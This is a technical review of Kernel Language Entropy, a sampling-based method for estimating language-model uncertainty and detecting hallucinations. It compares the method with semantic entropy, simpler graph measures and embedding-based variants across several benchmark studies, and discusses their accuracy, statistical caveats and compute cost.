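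Semantic entropy did worse in this experiment than in the *Nature* paper by Farquhar and colleagues. Here it averages 0.70 with Llama 2 70B Chat and 0.75 with Falcon 40B Instruct, while KLE averages 0.79 with both. Farquhar and colleagues tested these two models and others with the same datasets, prompt and sampling settings, and report averages for semantic entropy between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. One difference is that they used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment and GPT-4 to grade the answers, while the KLE experiment used DeBERTa and Llama 3 8B.

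DeBERTa's labels agree with human raters about 80% of the time, while the raters agree with each other 87% of the time. Both KLE and semantic entropy used these labels, so neither had better information. But KLE's lead may come partly from compensating for poor grouping, in which case better labels would narrow it. Nikitin and colleagues expect a stronger NLI model such as GPT-4 to improve KLE as well, but they didn't test this.

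### Comparing the kernels

In 48 experiments, the researchers compared several versions of KLE, including the Matérn kernel, KLE-c, combinations with the semantic entropy kernel, and edge weights based on DeBERTa's probabilities instead of its labels. All of them did better than semantic entropy, and the heat kernel on individual answers did best overall. Picking the best version after seeing the results makes that version look slightly better than it is, but this can't explain why all the others beat semantic entropy too.

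The heat kernel had a higher AUROC than $K_{\text{FULL}}$ in only 60% of the 60 pairs, just below the significance threshold. With default settings, $K_{\text{FULL}}$ beat semantic entropy in 83% of pairs, compared with 68% for the heat kernel.

### The James Hutton example

Nikitin and colleagues attribute KLE's advantage to cases where answers are similar but not equivalent. Their example is the Google query "who is responsible for introducing the principle of uniformitarianism?", for which the entailment test found only two equivalent answers. The sampled answers name James Hutton, but some add that he was Scottish, and others give the year 1785, the title of his book or a definition of the principle.

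If two of ten answers are equivalent and the other eight are each in their own group, discrete semantic entropy is 2.16 nats, close to the maximum of 2.30. If every pair has an entailment label in one direction and a neutral label in the other, KLE with the default settings is 0.50 nats. The model was sure about Hutton, so KLE's lower score is better.

The researchers infer from this and similar cases that KLE's advantage should grow as answers become longer and more nuanced, but they didn't test this by varying answer length. The scores in the table don't obviously fit the explanation either. For both models, KLE's largest lead is on SVAMP, where the answer is a single number with little detail to add. The sampled answers might have shown different amounts of working, which could split them in the same way, but checking this would require reading them.

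### How far the results generalize

Nikitin and colleagues use win rates as their main criterion because the error margins for a single pair depend more on the model and dataset than on the method. Winning under many conditions is better evidence than one large lead. But the binomial test treats the 60 pairs as independent, although they involve only six underlying models and five datasets. If KLE happens to suit the BioASQ questions, that alone could give it 12 wins. If only the datasets counted as independent, KLE would have to win on all five to reach significance (p = 0.03).

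There were 28 wins out of 30 with instruction-tuned models but only 15 out of 30 with base models, so the pairs also don't share one underlying win rate. The overall rate of 72% reflects the equal mix of the two types, and a test on instruction-tuned models alone would have given 93%.

Nikitin and colleagues left a larger gap by not testing KLE against the graph measures of Lin and colleagues. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) puts KLE in the same family as two of these measures, because all three analyze the eigenvalues or eigenvectors of a graph of answers.

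One of them, the eigenvalue sum, had already beaten semantic entropy in a similar share of tests. Lin and colleagues report AUARC for both scores on nine combinations of model and dataset, and the eigenvalue sum was higher on seven. On TriviaQA, it scored 0.850 against semantic entropy's 0.792 with the original Llama, and 0.931 against 0.940 with Llama 2. The models and questions differ from those in the KLE experiment, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But we can't tell from the KLE results whether the heat kernel and the von Neumann entropy add anything to a simpler measure of the same graph.

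All 12 models date from 2023, and every answer was a single sentence. Newer models get more of these questions right, and their remaining errors may be more consistent across samples, which would make them harder for KLE to detect.

Nikitin and colleagues say that the method needs careful evaluation before use on other tasks, such as writing code, and that kernels based on embeddings deserve study. They also list the extra computation needed to sample several answers as a limitation, though they consider it worthwhile where safety is critical. In the NeurIPS version, they add a recommendation to consider other methods for applications that need confidence estimates.

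## Independent tests of accuracy and cost

Nikitin and colleagues tested KLE only on models from 2023 and didn't compare it with the simpler graph measures of Lin and colleagues. Wang and Zhang included KLE and those measures in a comparison of 24 black-box methods on newer models. They used Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, all of which reasoned step by step before answering.

### Newer models and simpler measures

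Wang and Zhang ran KLE on the datasets TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and CoQA (questions within a conversation). For each model and dataset, they used 500 questions and sampled five answers to each. GPT-5.1 graded a separate low-temperature answer against the reference answer.

| AUROC | KLE | Semantic entropy | Average dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TriviaQA** | | | |
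| Qwen3-4B | 0.834 | 0.810 | 0.837 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.837 | 0.824 | 0.837 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.718 | 0.728 | 0.719 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.740 | 0.708 | 0.740 |
| **HotpotQA** | | | |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.781 | 0.761 | 0.780 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.807 | 0.799 | 0.812 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.824 | 0.816 | 0.827 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.777 | 0.749 | 0.780 |
| **CoQA** | | | |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.776 | 0.736 | 0.778 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.741 | 0.713 | 0.741 |
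| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.820 | 0.792 | 0.814 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.714 | 0.693 | 0.717 |
| **Mean** | 0.781 | 0.761 | 0.782 |

KLE beat semantic entropy on 11 of the 12 pairs, so its advantage isn't limited to older models. But its average lead was only 0.02, compared with 0.09 for Llama 2 70B Chat in the original experiment.

The last column is one of Lin and colleagues' measures, which averages how dissimilar the answers are. It needs no eigenvalues or entropy, yet it stays within 0.01 of KLE on every pair. The mathematics suggests a reason. When $t$ is small, the heat kernel has barely spread, and KLE is approximately

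$$\mathrm{KLE} \approx \ln N - \frac{t^2}{2N}\sum_{i \neq j} W_{ij}^2$$

KLE then depends mainly on the sum of the squared weights, which tends to rise and fall with the average similarity. Wang and Zhang used five answers and averaged the two NLI directions, so at $t = 0.3$ even five equivalent answers would give an exponent of only 1.5, compared with 6 for ten in the original version. KLE might differ more from the simpler measure with more answers or a larger $t$. Wang and Zhang found that sampling-based methods generally improve with more samples, but that would help both measures.

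KLE may also work less well with stronger models. On TriviaQA it scored 0.83 or more with the two Qwen models, which answered about 48% and 73% of the questions correctly. It scored only 0.72 and 0.74 with DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, which got almost 90% right. This would happen if a stronger model's remaining errors were more consistent. There was no such drop on HotpotQA, however, and Wang and Zhang suggest that GPT-5-mini's score may instead be lower because the model varies its wording more, which makes equivalent answers harder to recognize. GPT-5-mini's CoQA result is weak evidence either way, because the model got about 95% of those questions right, leaving only about 25 wrong answers.

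Some methods that ask the model to state its confidence did better than KLE. Verbalized probability distribution has the model list several candidate answers in a single response, with probabilities that sum to one. With one response it scored 0.771, close to the 0.781 that KLE scored with five samples and an NLI model. When Wang and Zhang combined several responses, it scored 0.825. SteerConf, which repeats the question with prompts that push the model toward caution or confidence, had the highest average, 0.826. The comparison isn't exact, because these methods rate the answers they produce, while KLE and the other sampling-based methods all rated the same low-temperature answers.

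Wang and Zhang also measured calibration, after using 50 separate questions to convert scores such as KLE's into confidences. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 13 percentage points for KLE, the second-smallest gap among the 11 sampling-based methods. It was 9 points for verbalized probability distribution with combined responses.

### Tests on labeled hallucinations

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* compares 46 uncertainty scores on four tasks, each with its own definition of a hallucination. In RAGTruth, models write summaries, answers and descriptions from supplied material, and human annotators mark every passage that the material doesn't support. PreciseWikiQA consists of short factual questions. LongWiki questions call for long answers, which the researchers split into separate claims to check. NonExistentRefusal questions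 are about invented things, and the model fails if it answers as if they exist.

The study used Mistral 7B and two Llama 2 models, with ten samples per question and KLE's default $t$ of 0.3. The table gives the results for Mistral. "Sequence probability" is an uncertainty score that rises as the probability of the whole answer falls, and "answer length" is the number of tokens in the answer.

| AUROC, Mistral 7B | KLE | Semantic entropy | Sequence probability | Answer length |
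|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| PreciseWikiQA | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| LongWiki | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| NonExistentRefusal | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

KLE works well on PreciseWikiQA, the task most like those in the original experiment, but it again has no advantage over simpler measures of the same graph. Lin and colleagues' eigenvalue sum scores 0.81 on this task, and their average dissimilarity scores 0.80.

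KLE scores higher than semantic entropy on LongWiki, but its score of 0.58 is too low to be much use. Nikitin and colleagues expected KLE's advantage to grow with longer answers. Mistral's LongWiki answers contain 39 claims on average, and a single similarity value between two such answers can't show which claims they disagree on.

KLE scored 0.29 on RAGTruth, well below chance, so responses with hallucinations usually had lower uncertainty scores than responses without them. One reason for a weak result is that the annotated responses came with the dataset, so KLE measured agreement among ten new samples rather than the response it was supposed to judge. That alone would only move the score toward 0.5. The reversal could arise because RAGTruth mixes three kinds of writing. If one kind produces both more hallucinations and more similar samples, KLE can rank responses backward across the whole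 dataset even if it works within each kind. Length may also contribute, since a longer response has more places for an unsupported statement.

On questions about invented things, KLE performs at chance, while semantic entropy scores 0.66. A model that accepts a question's false premise in every sample can look as consistent as one that always rejects it.

### Errors that a model repeats

Ten answers that all name Sydney as the capital of Australia get the same score, 0.15 nats, as ten that all name Canberra, because KLE's similarity matrix contains no information about whether the answers are correct.

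Repeated errors limit the AUROC that any score of this kind can reach. Suppose a share $r$ of the wrong answers are consistent errors that score just like correct answers, and the method ranks every other wrong answer above every correct one. A consistent error then outranks a correct answer half the time, so

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = (1-r)\times 1 + r \times 0.5 = 1 - \frac{r}{2}$$

If 40% of the errors are consistent, the best possible AUROC is 0.80. KLE averaged 0.78 in Wang and Zhang's test, which would correspond to 44% of the errors being consistent. The real share is probably lower, because KLE also misranks some of the other errors.

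More samples from the same model don't help with this, but a second model might. Wang and Zhang describe work by Xue and colleagues that compares a model's answer with another model's. In that work, even a weaker second model added useful information. Comparing models can only catch errors that the two don't share.

### Replacing the NLI model

KLE also makes mistakes that better comparisons between answers could prevent. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) point out that semantic entropy, KLE and similar scores all combine an operator that compares two answers with an aggregator that turns the comparisons into one number. Most research has gone into the aggregator, but they argue that the operator is the weaker part.

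To test this, they paired the shortest and longest correct answers to each of 1,000 questions, for example the name "Charles Darwin" and a full sentence that adds when he published his book. The NLI model gave these pairs an average entailment probability of only 0.29, because the extra detail prevents entailment in one direction. General sentence encoders, which turn each text into an embedding, instead rated answers with different meanings as similar. The researchers had a language model replace only the key fact in 1,000 correct answers, such as Darwin with Alfred Wallace, and the average similarity between the original and altered answers was 0.91.

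Hoche and colleagues therefore trained an encoder for the task. Llama 3.1 8B answered 3,160 questions ten times each, and a larger model marked every answer as correct or incorrect. They kept the 1,720 questions with at least two correct answers and one incorrect one. Each training example consisted of two correct answers, $a$ and $p$, and an incorrect answer $n$ to the same question. With $s$ as the similarity between two answers, training minimized

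$$\max\big(0,\; s(a,n) - s(a,p) + 0.2\big)$$

which is zero once the two correct answers are more similar to each other than $a$ is to the wrong one, by a margin of at least 0.2. The choice of wrong answers mattered. An entropy score based on the encoder averaged 0.759 with this training, but 0.705 when the wrong answers came from other questions, since the encoder could then tell them apart by topic.

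The researchers tested the encoder on three text models and three models that answer questions about images, with three datasets for each type and 20 sampled answers per question. They left each aggregator as it was and changed only the similarities:

| Mean AUROC, 18 pairs of model and dataset | Original operator | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.610 | 0.726 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.612 | 0.724 |
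| KLE, heat kernel | 0.677 | 0.756 |
| KLE, Matérn kernel | 0.682 | 0.756 |
| Von Neumann entropy without a graph | 0.679 | 0.759 |

The original operator was an NLI model in the first four rows and a general sentence encoder in the last.

Replacing the NLI model with the trained encoder improved KLE by 0.079, more than the 0.067 by which KLE beats semantic entropy when both use the NLI model. When both use the encoder, KLE's lead shrinks to 0.030. Even this may overstate the difference, because semantic entropy's score depends on the cutoff above which two answers count as equivalent. Hoche and colleagues fixed the cutoff at 0.5 in advance, but at 0.7 discrete semantic entropy reaches 0.751, almost the same as KLE. Much of KLE's original advantage therefore seems to come from being less affected by errors in comparing answers.

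The method in the last row of the table computes the von Neumann entropy directly from the encoder's similarities, without a Laplacian or heat kernel, and does as well as KLE. When the similarities are good, the heat kernel doesn't appear to add anything.

Several details of the experiment may exaggerate the encoder's benefit. The models could answer at any length, whereas Nikitin and colleagues asked for one brief sentence, which is easier for an NLI model to handle. KLE's edge weights were entailment probabilities, so neutral labels added nothing to them, unlike in the original version. The gains also varied widely, from 0.184 on the WebQuestions dataset to 0.008 on ADVQA, which contains deliberately difficult questions about images.

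The encoder doesn't solve the problem of repeated errors. Hoche and colleagues report a similarity of 0.975 between two sentences that name Paris as the capital of France, and 0.980 between two that wrongly name Madrid. They consider this correct, because an operator should measure agreement, not truth. But two pairs are weak evidence that the encoder treats right and wrong answers alike, especially since its training never included two matching wrong answers as a positive example. If it has learned to place wrong answers slightly further apart, some of its gain comes from the correctness labels.

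### What KLE costs to run

KLE uses compute to generate $N$ answers, compare them and calculate the entropy. The NLI model makes $N(N-1)$ comparisons, which is 90 for ten answers and 380 for 20. The entropy calculation adds negligible compute, because finding the eigenvalues of a ten-by-ten matrix takes on the order of a thousand operations, while each comparison runs a neural network with hundreds of millions of parameters.

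Semantic entropy can use fewer comparisons because of its greedy grouping. If group $k$ in order of appearance has $m_k$ answers and there are $M$ groups, the number of pairs it tests is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{M} k\,m_k - M$$

Semantic entropy saves the most comparisons over KLE when the model answers consistently. If all ten answers are equivalent, it needs nine tests, or 18 comparisons counting both directions, which is a fifth of what KLE needs. If the answers form groups of six, three and one, in that order, it needs 12 tests and at most 24 comparisons. If all ten answers differ, it must test all 45 pairs and can need as many comparisons as KLE, although it can skip the second direction whenever the first one fails.

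Hoche and colleagues' timings don't show this saving. They report 1.18 seconds per question for semantic entropy and 1.21 for KLE. The times are probably this close because they computed the full matrix for both. With the trained encoder, KLE took 0.04 seconds. The encoder processes each answer once, so 20 answers take 20 passes instead of 380, and comparing the resulting lists of numbers takes almost no time. If the time is proportional to the number of comparisons, the original KLE would take about 0.29 seconds for ten answers on the same hardware.

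These times exclude generating the answers, which often takes longer than comparing them. If sampling the answers takes ten seconds, a 30-fold speedup in comparing them cuts the total by only about 10%. Generation takes up an even larger share of the total for models that reason before answering, such as those in Wang and Zhang's test, where each response could run to 8,192 tokens. An operator can sample the answers in parallel to reduce the delay, but still has to pay for all of them.

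KLE adds very little computation to a system that already uses similar scores. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, the software generated the samples and NLI probabilities once per question and reused them for every score that needed them. Running the full set of scores on up to 2,000 questions took 5 to 87 GPU-hours, depending on the model and dataset.

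### Cheaper versions

Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)*, replace the NLI model with a general sentence encoder that they don't train further. They encode each answer together with the question and calculate the weight between two answers from the distance between their embeddings $e_i$ and $e_j$:

$$W_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert e_i - e_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

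The bandwidth $\sigma$ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. The remaining steps are the same as in KLE, with $t = 0.3$.

The test used the same five datasets and sampling settings as the original experiment, with six 7-billion-parameter models and 400 questions per dataset. EGKE's average AUROC of 0.793 was the highest of all the methods compared, including KLE. EGKE beat semantic entropy about half the time on AUROC and more often on AUARC.

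This success seems to conflict with Hoche and colleagues' finding that a general encoder rates contradictory answers as 0.91 similar. The bandwidth $\sigma$ may explain the discrepancy. For embeddings of length one, the weight equals $\exp(-(1-c)/\sigma^2)$, where $c$ is the similarity that Hoche and colleagues measured. At $\sigma = 0.7$, a similarity of 0.91 gives a weight of 0.83, so contradictory answers would still be treated as similar. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the weight is 0.0001, and even a similarity of 0.99 gives only 0.37. Sankalpana and colleagues tried bandwidths from 0.1 to 0.7 and found that 0.1 consistently worked best.

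A narrow bandwidth also treats differently worded versions of the same answer as unrelated. This drawback should matter less when every answer is one short sentence than when some are single words and others are paragraphs. Other tests gave mixed results. In Hoche and colleagues' experiment, the untrained encoder was about as accurate as KLE with an NLI model (0.679 against 0.677). In Wang and Zhang's, two methods based on general embeddings averaged 0.765 and 0.771, slightly below KLE's 0.781. General encoders save most of the comparison time with little loss of accuracy, but they still require several generated answers.

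Working with individual tokens can avoid that requirement. Dentan and colleagues' Kernel Token Contradiction adapts KLE in this direction, and Hoche and colleagues found a use for their encoder that needs only one answer. They start from the entropy $H_t$ of the model's next-token distribution at each position $t$ and take a weighted average:

$$U = \sum_t w_t H_t$$

The weight $w_t$ is proportional to the length of the encoder's vector for token $t$. This length tends to be greatest for the words that answer the question. In 232 correct TriviaQA answers, the token with the largest weight was part of the reference answer 72% of the time, compared with 3.9% for a random token.

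Weighting the tokens raised the mean AUROC from 0.640 to 0.678, which matches KLE with an NLI model and 20 samples. On HotpotQA, however, AUROC fell from 0.738 to 0.699. Unlike KLE, the method needs the model's token probabilities, so it doesn't work with services that return only text.
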